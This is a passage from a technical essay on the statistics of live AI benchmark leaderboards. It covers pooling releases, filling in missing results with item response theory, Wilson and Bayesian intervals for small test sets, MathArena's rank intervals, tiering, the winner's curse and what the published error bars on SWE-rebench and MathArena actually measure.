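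These formulas assume that the maintainers keep each model's old answers. If they rerun every model on the whole window each month, the gap will also move because answers to the shared items vary randomly between runs. With single runs and an even split between the two kinds of noise, the typical change for a six-month window would be 2.8 points instead of 1.5, although the rankings would be no less accurate.

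LiveBench's updates are also less even than the formula assumes. The second update replaced 132 questions, all in mathematics, which is one of six equally weighted categories in the overall score. If the maintainers kept the old answers, the update could not have changed the other five category scores and so provided no new check on them. A 6-point change in a model's mathematics score would then have moved its overall score by one point.

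### When models have not answered the same items

A pool is easiest to use when every model has answered every item, but leaderboards add and retire models too quickly for that. On 20 March 2026 alone, SWE-rebench's maintainers added seven models and retired ten. Readers can choose the time window on its leaderboard, and a model that lacks results for part of that window is listed at the bottom with no score. Even with the window set to February 2026, 63 of the 97 entries had no score. A longer window reduces the noise, but fewer models may be ranked, and the newest ones may be left out.

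The maintainers could fill the gaps by running new models on old tasks. SWE-rebench lists an average cost of $1.12 per problem for Claude Opus 4.6. If that is the price of one attempt, five runs on all 860 tasks in the dataset Andriushchenko published would cost about $4,800, compared with about $320 for the 57 tasks from February. Many of the 860 tasks would also be older than the model.

Averaging whatever results each model has would be cheaper, but it would favour models that happened to be tested on easier sets. The scores for January and February 2026 show how large this effect can be. Most of the January figures below come from AI-Radar's report on that month's 48 tasks, and the rest from SWE-rebench. The last column shows how much each model's odds of success rose, where the odds are the share of tasks it solved divided by the share it did not.

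| Model | January | February | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 51.0% | 64.4% | 1.74 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 1.73 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 1.79 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 1.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 2.31 |

Every model gained at least 13 points. The February tasks may have been easier, but the maintainers also changed the test that month. They removed the worked demonstrations from the prompt, dropped the 80-step limit, and for some tasks told the agent the names of the functions that the tests would call. Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program, gained only 5.5 points. The prompt and step limit belong to SWE-rebench's standard agent, so changing them would not have helped Claude Code. Its smaller gain suggests that the new set-up explains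 much of the rise, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one program and about 50 tasks a month.

Whatever the cause, simple averaging would rank models incorrectly here if one lacked a month's results. Suppose GPT-5.4, which scored 62.8% in February, had no January result. It would rank above Claude Opus 4.6, which averages 59.1% over all 105 tasks, even though GPT-5.4 scored 2.5 points lower on the only tasks they both attempted.

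One solution is to estimate the missing score. The odds of most models in the table rose by a factor of about 1.8, so dividing GPT-5.4's February odds by 1.8 gives an estimated January score of about 48%. Its average over the 105 tasks is then about 56%, which puts Opus 4.6 ahead again. This estimate is rough. If the February changes had helped GPT-5.4 as much as they helped GLM-5, its January score would have been 42%.

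MathArena's maintainers use a more general version of this idea. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a single "expected performance" for each model, averaged across all the benchmarks on the platform. Running every model on every benchmark would cost too much, so they retire older models and fill in missing results with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. They modelled their approach on the Epoch Capability Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

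In a common form of item response theory, each model has an ability θ and each benchmark has a difficulty *b* (no longer the contamination advantage) and a slope *a*:

ln(odds of success) = *a*(θ − *b*)

A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the existing results, and the formula then predicts the missing ones. If all the slopes are equal, moving from one benchmark to another multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, as in the SWE-rebench example. Different slopes allow for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Results from retired models still help to estimate each benchmark's difficulty.

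Such an estimate lets MathArena's maintainers combine very different sets. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists 12 benchmarks added since the first MathArena paper, with 560 problems in total. They range from the 6 problems of the 2026 USA Math Olympiad to 168 picture-based questions for middle-school students. Four are proof competitions with 6 to 12 problems each, which the paper describes as too few to compare models reliably.

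But a combined score based on 560 problems can be noisier than a single test with 560 problems. If each of the 12 benchmarks has equal weight and a model scores near 50% on all of them, a single run has a standard error of 3.4 points, about the same as a test with 215 equally weighted problems. The four proof competitions contain only 38 problems but would contribute two-thirds of the variance. Weighting each benchmark by its number of problems would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, but the picture questions would then make up 30% of the score.

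The estimates for missing results also depend on the assumption that one ability explains a model's results everywhere. This assumption can fail badly. In LiveBench's 2024 scores, OpenAI's o1-mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close overall, at 56.7 and 58.5, but o1-mini led by 15.6 points in reasoning and trailed by 19 in coding. Predicting o1-mini's coding score from its other results would have produced a large overestimate. MathArena covers only mathematics, where abilities are probably more closely related, but its benchmarks include visual puzzles, research questions and formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* finds that leading models have nearly mastered the easier competitions but still cannot use Lean reliably on difficult research problems.

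The way maintainers choose items can bias a pool too. To build the Apex benchmark, MathArena's maintainers tested leading models from August 2025 on difficult competition problems and kept the 12 that none of them solved. An equally able model left out of that test could score higher on Apex, because the maintainers didn't choose the problems based on its failures. Including Apex in an average carries some of the tested models' disadvantage into their combined scores and also affects the ability estimates used to fill in missing results elsewhere.

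## The case for keeping releases small and publishing the uncertainty

Maintainers can rank models on each small release as it appears and publish how uncertain the ranking is. This avoids the delay of pooling releases and, because all the questions are new, the contamination risk. Readers can still see large differences between models, but not small ones.

Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on the 20 problems in MathArena's Project Euler set. GPT-5 solved 55%, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast 47.5% each, and o4-mini 43.75%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.25% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.5%. A statistical test placed the first four models ahead of the last two but could not separate GPT-5 from either version of Grok. A set of 20 problems can therefore give a useful result, provided that the uncertainty is reported with it, because a bare ranking from first to sixth would imply differences that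 the data don't support.

Balunovic and colleagues also point out that organisers have long used small competitions to evaluate people, which suggests that small competitions can be reliable. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a competition only has to pick its own winners, and the scores on the day decide that. People read a leaderboard as a claim about how models will do on other problems, so luck matters much more.

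### Confidence intervals for small sets

The simple 95% interval from the first section relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. With few items, the approximation is poor, and the standard error is also unreliable because it is calculated from the observed score. If a model solves all 15 problems in a set, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 15 problems can't prove that the model never fails.

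Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this problem in real results. From MathArena's data, they took each model's first attempt at the 15 problems of the AIME 2025 II, half of that year's contest. Some of the normal intervals had zero width and others went past 100%. The same happened on a 20-question test of tool use, in which models spell out words with 26 tools that each type one letter.

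They then used simulated data, for which they knew the true solve rates, to measure how often the intervals miss the true rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 sets of answers for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For every set they built intervals by several methods, then calculated each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate. Coverage should be 95% for a 95% interval.

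With 100 items, the normal intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The table gives the coverage at the three smaller sample sizes, calculated exactly for the same set-up.

| Items | Coverage of the normal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

Much of the loss comes from perfect and zero scores. If all true rates are equally likely, all possible scores are too, so a model tested on 10 items has a 2 in 11 chance of a score that gives an interval with no width. The intervals are also unreliable for scores close to either end. With 30 items, the normal interval contains the true rate 96% of the time if the model solved 15, 82% if it solved 29, and never if it solved all 30. This therefore matters a lot for MathArena, where leading models score above 90%, and much less for a month of SWE-rebench, where they score about 60%.

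The Wilson interval fixes this by changing where the standard error comes from. It keeps every true rate *p* that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error that *p* itself implies:

|score − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*. If the model solved *s* of *n* items, its solutions are the ends of the interval:

centre = (*s* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84)

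half-width = 1.96 / (*n* + 3.84) × √( *s*(*n* − *s*)/*n* + 0.96 )

The interval's centre is roughly the score the model would have with two more successes and two more failures. This pulls the centre towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes our beliefs about the true rate before seeing any results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*), and the interval is its middle 95%.

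| Solved | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 79.6% to 100% | 79.4% to 99.8% |
| 28 of 30 | 84.4% to 102.3% | 78.7% to 98.2% | 78.6% to 98.0% |
| 30 of 50 | 46.4% to 73.6% | 46.2% to 72.4% | 46.1% to 72.4% |

In the simulations, both the Wilson and the Bayesian intervals kept close to the intended coverage at all four sizes. The Bayesian interval was bound to do so, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the distribution they used as the prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal interval's. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its success is more informative. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

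These formulas assume independent items with one answer each. But bugs from one software project may be hard for the same reason, and repeated runs on one bug have even more in common. Bowyer and colleagues give each such cluster its own solve rate, drawn from Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)), where θ is the model's overall rate and a larger *d* makes the clusters more alike. (Wang's U-shaped curve for solve rates is the case *d* = 1.) In their simulations, only the Bayesian interval built on this model had the right coverage at every size. The usual adjustment for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow on small sets.

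A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better than another. In the first section's example, model A solved 8 items that model B missed, and B solved 5 that A missed. If A's true share of the items only one model solves was equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0% to 100%, there is a 79% chance that A is the better model. Many readers will find that easier to use than a statement that the difference is not significant.

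### A score of 33% on the hardest problems

A widely noticed result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, shows why the number of items should appear beside the score. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on the benchmark's Hard problems, a level experts had not expected until 2030. It cited a chart from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects experts' predictions about AI.

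A score of one third could mean 100 of 300 problems or 5 of 15. The Wilson interval for 100 of 300 is 28% to 39%, which would leave little doubt that the model was near the 2030 forecast. For 5 of 15, the interval is 15% to 58%, so the model might solve more than half of such problems or fewer than a fifth. Solving one more or one fewer of the 15 would also change the score by almost 7 percentage points.

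Suppose the score did come from 15 problems and the experts' median forecast for that date was 14%. The forecast would lie just below the Wilson interval, but the wider Clopper–Pearson interval, which starts at 12%, would include it. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve at least 5 of 15 problems about 5% of the time. The result would therefore be some evidence that the experts were too cautious, but it could not show whether progress was years ahead of their forecast.

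### How MathArena computes rank intervals

An interval for each score still leaves readers to work out what it means for the ranking. Balunovic and colleagues do that for them by computing a rank interval, the range of positions that the data allow for a model. They compare the model with each of its rivals using a paired permutation test:

1. Take both models' answers to the same problems, marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and add up the differences between them.
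2. If the models are equally good on these problems, swapping their answers should make no difference on average. Swap each pair of answers with a probability of 50% and add up the differences again.
3. Repeat this many times to see what totals chance alone produces.
4. If the real total is more extreme than all but a small share of these, usually 5%, count the difference between the models as significant.

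If *B* of the *N* models on the board are significantly better than this one and *W* are significantly worse, its rank interval is

[1 + *B*, *N* − *W*]

On the Project Euler set, three of the six models did significantly worse than GPT-5 and none did significantly better, so its rank interval is 1 to 3.

The test compares the 8 to 5 split from the earlier example with tosses of 13 fair coins, which give a result at least that uneven 58% of the time. Model A would need to win 11 of the 13 for the difference to be significant, since a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 happens by chance 9% of the time.

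This also puts a lower limit on the size of a useful release. If two models each attempt five problems once, and one solves all five while the other solves none, that result would still happen by chance 6% of the time, so no result can be significant at 5%. With six problems, a significant result requires one model to solve all of them and the other none. Olympiads have six problems. Partial marks and repeated attempts add some information, but Balunovic and colleagues advise caution in comparing models with similar scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

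GPT-5's rank intervals show how much the result can vary between contests of similar size:

| Contest | Problems | GPT-5's score | GPT-5's rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 95.0% | 1 to 9 |
| HMMT | 30 | 88.3% | 1 to 10 |
| BRUMO (Brown University) | 30 | 91.7% | 1 to 17 |
| CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon) | 40 | 90.0% | 1 to 4 |
| All four | 130 | 91.3% | 1 to 4 |

BRUMO was too easy to separate the leaders. Eighteen of its 32 models scored between 85% and 96%, so any two of them disagreed on few problems. CMIMC had ten more problems and spread the models out more. It narrowed the range of plausible ranks for GPT-5 as much on its own as all four contests did together. A maintainer who can choose between contests may therefore gain more from a harder one than from a slightly longer one.

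The rank intervals are probably too narrow, for two reasons. First, the AIME board has 51 models, so each interval depends on 50 tests, and Balunovic and colleagues describe no correction for running that many. If nine other models are exactly as good as a given model, a 5% error rate per test gives 0.45 false differences on average, and each one makes the interval too narrow. Second, the test swaps each of a model's four answers to a problem separately, so 30 problems supply 120 pairs. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to a problem, its four attempts provide little more evidence than one, but the test treats them as four independent results.

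Correcting for the number of tests makes real differences harder to detect. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Fifty-one models make 2,550 ordered pairs, so each test would have to pass at 0.002%. Two models that disagree on 13 problems could never meet that threshold, because even a 13 to 0 result in one direction has a probability of 0.012%. With many models and few items, rank intervals corrected for all the comparisons can be so wide that they rule out very little.

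### Ties and tiers

The simpler method of giving models the same position whenever the data cannot separate them can produce contradictions. On Project Euler, GPT-5 was significantly better than o4-mini, but neither version of Grok differed significantly from either model. If GPT-5 ties with Grok 4 and Grok 4 ties with o4-mini, then GPT-5 should also tie with o4-mini, which contradicts the test result.

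Two recent papers solve this by grouping models into tiers, using different rules. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) starts a tier with the top model and adds the next model down if its rank interval shares at least one rank with the interval of every model already in the tier. Otherwise, that model starts a new tier. On Project Euler, the first four models form one tier because ranks 2 and 3 lie in all four intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro form another.

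In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) assign each model to a tier by counting the longest chain of significant differences above it. No model is significantly above GPT-5 or either version of Grok, so they are in tier 1. GPT-5 is significantly above o4-mini, which puts o4-mini in tier 2, and o4-mini is significantly above the last two models, which puts them in tier 3. If the differences in the chain are real, a model in tier 3 can rank no higher than third. But a model in tier 2 is not necessarily worse than every model in tier 1. For example, o4-mini may not be worse than Grok 4.

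Neither rule shows that the models in a tier are equally good. The size of a tier also depends on the interval level chosen. Xu and colleagues usually report 80% rank intervals, which put 13 of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified in the leading tier. With 95% intervals the tier grows to 24 entries, and with 99% to 29. A leaderboard that shows tiers should therefore show the interval level next to them.

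### Why the top score is too high

The highest score on a leaderboard is usually too high, even if each model's score is right on average. A model is more likely to come first when the questions happen to suit it, so the top score tends to include some good luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

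The effect can be large on small sets. Suppose ten models would each solve half of all possible problems, and a release has 50 problems. The rule of thumb from the first section gives a standard error of 7.1 points for the gap between any two models. The highest of the ten scores would then average about 58%, even though every model's true rate is 50%. With 200 problems, it would still average about 54%.

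Xu and colleagues estimate the excess by repeating the selection on random samples of the board's own tasks, a method called the bootstrap. They draw *m* of the *N* tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on that sample. They then subtract the sample winner's score on the full board from its score on the sample, which shows how much it gained from a lucky draw. After 5,000 samples they compute

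correction = √(*m*/*N*) × average gain of the sample winners

and subtract the result from the board's top score. They apply the same procedure to second place, third place and so on. The number of tasks *m* must be smaller than *N*, about 33 for a board of 50. Otherwise the small gaps on the board, which may be luck themselves, would have too much influence on which model wins each sample. The square root scales the result back, because a smaller sample exaggerates the noise.

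| Board | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |

The two 50-task boards needed the largest corrections in the table, at 3.9 and 3.1 points. But the Tau2 Telecom board, which tests models as customer-service agents, had a clear leader with only 114 tasks, so a small set can determine first place when the leader is far enough ahead.

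Even on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, 7 of the 13 record scores that developers announced in 2025 beat the previous record by less than the 0.9-point correction. The median gain across all 13 was 0.8 points.

To test their method, Xu and colleagues randomly split the tasks on each of 14 leaderboards in half, chose the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.4 points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points. In simulations of SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overestimate of the winner's score from 1.4 points to 0.2. The typical error of a single winner's score fell much less, from 2.0 points to 1.6, because the correction removes the average effect of luck but doesn't account for how lucky a particular winner was. It may also overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the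 noise.

Maintainers of a live benchmark can also check a winner by scoring it again on the next release. The new questions played no part in choosing it, so its lead on them doesn't include the luck that put it first. A rolling window is less useful for this because most of the questions that favoured the winner stay in the next ranking. This advantage partly offsets the noise of separate small releases, as long as the maintainers retest the same models.

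### Looking at the results more than once

A 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time only if someone fixes the number of items in advance and computes the interval once. In practice, people watch results come in, stop when the ranking looks clear and collect more when it looks close. Every look is another chance for a false difference to appear, and stopping at a clear result makes the published ranking more likely to contain one.

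Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Their 95% rank intervals already corrected for the number of pairs. Even so, at least one false statement appeared in 30% to 51% of simulations, depending on the test, compared with 3.3% to 3.6% when the ranking was checked only once, at a planned point.

Their alternative works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of it on every item that model A will beat model B:

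new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ*Z*)

Here *Z* is 1 if only A solves the item, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. This version applies to items drawn at random from a large population. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 units, so an observer can check the result after every item without raising the error rate. Since the best fraction to bet depends on the unknown gap between the models, Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50%.

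For the 8 to 5 split, this gives an average wealth of 1.16, which is almost no evidence that A is better. If either model could be better, the wealth has to reach about 40, and with 13 disagreements only a 13 to 0 result is enough. The permutation test, used once, needed 11 to 2, so on small sets, being able to look at the results at any time requires a more lopsided split.

With more than two models, the method starts from every possible ordering, including ties. It rejects an ordering once the average wealth of the bets that should fail if that ordering is true reaches 20, and reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common. In the simulation with six equal models, 1.6% of cases produced a false statement. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings. For larger boards, an optimisation method called integer programming can find the same differences without listing every ordering.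 A quicker shortcut may find fewer differences.

Khosravi and Huo also tried the method on older results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used six static benchmarks much larger than a monthly live release. Among the top twenty models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, half of the true differences were clear by the halfway point, but on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, none were. This suggests that monthly releases of about 50 items will rarely separate leading models if observers can check the results at any time.

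The method also requires a list of models fixed at the start, which most live leaderboards don't have. Maintainers may drop a model partway through, based only on the scores so far, but they may not add one, and SWE-rebench added seven in a single day. A simpler remedy is to decide in advance how often to test the rankings. If a maintainer publishes a ranking every month and tests each one at a significance level of about 0.4% instead of 5%, the chance of any false statement in a year stays below 5%. At the 5% level, twelve separate releases could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false statement.

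### Do readers just want a winner?

One objection, which has some support, is that most people will read the names at the top and ignore the intervals. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), who present *MÖVE*, a regularly updated benchmark for the German public sector, observe from their work with public institutions that press coverage of new releases, or a preference for domestic suppliers, often drives the choice of model. People who choose that way are unlikely to study rank intervals.

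Readers who want a winner are usually choosing a model, so they need to know which differences they can ignore. Across MathArena's four final-answer contests, GPT-5 scored 91.3% and Grok 4 Fast 90.6%, with rank intervals of 1 to 4 and 1 to 5. One run through a contest cost an average of $4.83 with GPT-5 and $0.18 with Grok 4 Fast. A reader who looks only at first place would pay about 27 times as much for a lead that may not exist. If price doesn't matter, the top model is still a reasonable choice, because the evidence favours it, even if only weakly.

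Error bars are easy to overlook, so maintainers can also show the uncertainty in the ranks themselves, by printing "1–4" in the rank column or listing a whole tier under one position. Xu and colleagues also publish how often each model comes first when they resample the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Readers can still pick a winner from those figures, but they can see that their pick is more likely than not to be wrong.

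The objection is strongest when the leading tier is very large. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, 19 of 81 models are in the leading tier, and a reader with a shortlist of five good models may find all five there. The 50 tasks rule out dozens of weaker models but barely help that reader choose among the five. Some readers will then turn to a leaderboard that names a single winner, even if its data are no better.

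## What the published error bars count and leave out

An error bar gives the likely distance between a score and a true value, so its correct size depends on how that true value is defined. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 new bugs. The true value could be the share of those 50 bugs that the model would solve on average over many attempts, or the share it would solve of all the bugs that might have been in the set. Run-to-run noise adds error to the estimate of either value. Item-sampling noise adds error only to the estimate of the second, because the first covers just those 50 bugs.

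On SWE-rebench, an error bar for the second target can be three to five times as wide as one for the first.

### These items or items like them

The best argument for treating the items as fixed is that nobody drew them at random. Contest organisers design an olympiad as a set. Badertdinov and colleagues built the first SWE-rebench set from issues filed in 2025, and kept only those with descriptions of 16 to 1,000 words and fixes that changed at most three files. Calculating an error bar for all the bugs that might have been in the set means assuming a random draw from a population that nobody has listed.

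Some claims are also about specific questions. Balunovic and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 16 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three short of a bronze medal. The medal threshold applies only to that year's six problems, so the chance that GPT-5 would have done better on six others is irrelevant to whether it reached the threshold.

Checks on the test set-up work the same way. MathArena's maintainers originally let models run code up to 20 times per Project Euler problem. When they raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. To tell whether the old limit had lowered the model's score on these problems, they only needed to rule out random variation between runs.

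The best argument for the other target is that developers have already fixed those 50 bugs, so nobody needs a model to fix them. People read a leaderboard to predict how a model will do on their own work. Maintainers describe their benchmarks in the same terms. Badertdinov and colleagues say that SWE-rebench measures a model's ability to understand a real software issue and write a correct fix. This ability extends beyond any one set of tasks.

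The design of a live benchmark also suggests this target, since replacing old questions with new ones makes sense if both sets represent a larger pool of questions. If the target were the particular questions in a release, it would change with every release, and comparing releases could show only that one set was easier than another.

Some benchmark questions do come from a well-defined population, which weakens the objection that there is no population to sample from. For one LiveBench task, White and colleagues pick a random column from a random data table and ask the model to name it. For another, they generate logic puzzles with a program that could produce many more. SWE-bench-Live's Lite subset is a sample from a larger dataset that Zhang and colleagues also published.

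When a sample makes up much of a finite population, the item-sampling error shrinks. With *n* items sampled from a population of *N*, it is multiplied by

√(1 − *n*/*N*)

The full SWE-bench-Live dataset had 1,319 tasks spread fairly evenly over almost 16 months, so the six months behind Lite contained about 500. Lite has 300 of them, so the multiplier is about 0.63 if the target is all the tasks from those six months. One side of the dispute takes the target to be a much larger population, such as all similar issues on GitHub, which makes the multiplier close to 1. The other side takes the target to be the sample itself, so *n* equals *N* and the multiplier is zero.

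When items are hand-picked, the population they represent is vague, so the uncertainty about new items is hard to calculate, but it is not zero. Treating the items as independent random draws is imperfect but usually much closer to the truth than leaving that uncertainty out.

If the items are treated as fixed, a maintainer can say that a model would have earned a medal, that a new setting changed its score on the same tasks, or that the model beat a rival on this release. Claims that one model is better at fixing bugs, that models are improving, or that a model does worse on recent issues extend to items outside the set, so their error bars must include item-sampling noise.

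### What the five leaderboards report

The table lists what each team publishes. The date is that of the document or website.

| Benchmark | Date | Published error | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| LiveBench | 2024 | 95% bootstrap interval | Both kinds of noise, if the bootstrap resamples questions | Chart in the paper; website unconfirmed |
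| SWE-rebench | 2025 and May 2026 | Standard error over five runs | Run-to-run noise | Paper and website |
| SWE-bench-Live | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| MathArena | 2025 | 95% interval based on all answers | A mixture that fits neither target | Paper |
| MathArena | 2026 | Same formula | Same mixture | Paper's methods and the website's detailed leaderboard |

LiveBench's intervals are the most likely to suit the broader target. A bootstrap over questions estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of questions. It also captures run-to-run noise, because each recorded answer contains some. But White and colleagues show the intervals only in a chart, and their table of the top 15 models gives scores without them. The models in second to sixth place are within 2.5 points of one another, while with 1,000 questions the interval around a single score is about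 3 points either way. A reader who uses only the table would see a clear order among five models that the data barely separate.

SWE-rebench's error is the standard deviation of a model's five run scores, divided by √5. Every run uses the same tasks, so the five scores differ only through run-to-run noise. The error accounts for randomness in agents' behaviour, as SWE-rebench says it does. But it is the only error shown beside the score, so readers can easily mistake it for the whole uncertainty.

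The website also reports pass@5, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of five runs. This is a score rather than an error bar, but it contains information about item-sampling noise.

### MathArena's pooled intervals

Balunovic and colleagues treat every answer as an independent trial, as in their permutation test, and calculate

variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

where *p* is the model's score and *N* is the total number of answers, four per problem. The 20 Project Euler problems give 80 answers, so GPT-5's score of 55% gets an interval of ± 10.9 points.

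The variance formula from the first section shows what this measures. Let ρ be the share of *p*(1 − *p*) that comes from differences between items, and let *K* be the number of runs on each of *n* items, so that *N* = *nK*. The correct variances for the two targets are

these items: (1 − ρ) × *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

items like these: (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) × *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

MathArena's formula gives an interval that is too wide for the first target and too narrow for the second, unless ρ is zero and every problem is equally hard for the model. If the variance is evenly split between the two sources, the correct interval for GPT-5 is ± 7.7 points on these 20 problems and ± 17.2 points on problems like them, compared with the published ± 10.9.

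Balunovic and colleagues also checked their method by repeating the runs. They collected 100 answers per problem from each of four models, divided each model's answers into 25 groups of four, and calculated a score from each group. On the HMMT contest, each model's 25 scores were close together, and they conclude that averaging over four runs works well. This is good evidence that little run-to-run noise remains in a four-run average. But all 25 scores come from the same 30 problems, so they don't measure how much the score would change with 30 other problems.

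The 2026 paper includes a more formal check. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares five ways of building an interval:

1. the pooled normal interval, which uses the formula above;
2. the Wilson interval, calculated from the same pooled answers;
3. a per-question interval, which estimates the run-to-run variance of each question from its four answers and adds these up;
4. the same interval with each question's success rate pulled slightly towards 50%;
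5. an interval based on how much the models' average marks vary from question to question.

The researchers treated their item response model's predicted success rates for each question as the true rates. For each model and benchmark, they kept the questions fixed, simulated 1,000 new evaluations with four answers per question, and counted how often each interval contained the model's true average on those questions.

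| 95% interval | Coverage in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Pooled normal | 96.0% |
| Wilson | 98.8% |
| Per-question | 87.8% |
| Per-question, smoothed | 98.5% |
| Spread between questions | 96.8% |

They kept the pooled normal interval because its coverage, 96.0%, came closest to 95%. This doesn't show that the formula has the right variance, even for fixed questions. The Wilson interval uses the same pooled answers, and its coverage of 98.8% suggests that pooling makes intervals too wide for this target, as the algebra predicts. The normal interval's 96.0% is probably an average over intervals that are too wide in the middle of the scale and too narrow near the top, where many models score on saturated contests.

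The per-question method estimates the right quantity for fixed questions, but much of its poor result comes from dividing by four instead of three when calculating each question's variance from four answers. This makes the variance too small by a quarter on average and the interval 13% too narrow, which alone would reduce coverage from 95% to about 91%. Dividing by three would remove the bias in the variance.

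A larger problem is that the simulation never draws new questions, so it cannot test how often the intervals contain a model's true rate on similar problems. If the variance were split evenly, the pooled 95% interval would contain that rate only about 78% of the time. If all the variance came from differences between problems, coverage would be 67%. The researchers could test this with the statistical model they have already fitted by drawing a new set of question difficulties for every simulated evaluation.

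Their choice fits what they set out to measure. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the ideal check as evaluating the same model on the same benchmark many times, so the target is performance on the existing questions. Reading the resulting intervals as the uncertainty in a model's mathematical ability would be a mistake.

In another of the paper's tests, the researchers did vary the questions by leaving out one family of benchmarks at a time and recalculating each model's expected performance. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten every time, but one of the ten moved by as many as five places. The intervals on individual scores do not include this source of uncertainty.

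### GPT-4.1's fall on SWE-rebench

The choice of target completely changes the reading of GPT-4.1's fall from 31.1% on the January 2025 tasks to 26.7% on those from March and April, the one decline that Badertdinov and colleagues call noticeable. The published standard errors are 0.79 points for the first score and 1.09 for the second. These errors combine to

√(0.79² + 1.09²) = 1.35 points

so the fall of 4.4 points is 3.3 standard errors, which looks like strong evidence of a real decline.

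To add item-sampling noise, we need the number of tasks in each period. We can work this out from the pass@5 column, because each entry must be a whole number of tasks divided by the total. GPT-4.1's January figure of 44.4% fits 52 of 117, and its later figure of 39.0% fits 41 of 105. All 13 models' January figures fit a total of 117, and all their later figures fit 105. No other pair of totals fits both columns without exceeding the 294 tasks in the whole benchmark. The two periods account for 222 tasks, so the remaining 72 are presumably from February.

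For each task, let *y* be the share of the five runs in which GPT-4.1 solved it. The score *p* is the average of *y* across tasks. The variance of *y* between tasks, divided by the number of tasks, estimates the full variance of *p*. This estimate includes both kinds of noise, since five runs don't average away all the randomness in *y*.

The published table omits the individual values of *y*, but *p* limits their variance. That variance is largest if the model solved some tasks in every run and the rest in none. In that case, the variance of the mean is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the difference between the two periods has a standard error of 6.1 points.

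The pass@5 figure, *f*, narrows the range. A share 1 − *f* of the tasks must have *y* = 0, and every other task must have a *y* between 0.2 and 1. The variance is smallest if all the tasks solved at least once have the same *y*, which must then be *p*/*f*. It is largest if the model solved each of them either once or five times. This gives

smallest variance = *p*²(1/*f* − 1) / *n*

largest variance = (1.2*p* − 0.2*f* − *p*²) / *n*

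| GPT-4.1 | January | March–April | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 117 | 105 | |
| Score | 31.1% | 26.7% | 4.4 points |
| Solved at least once | 44.4% | 39.0% | |
| Published standard error | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.35 |
| Smallest full standard error | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Largest, using pass@5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
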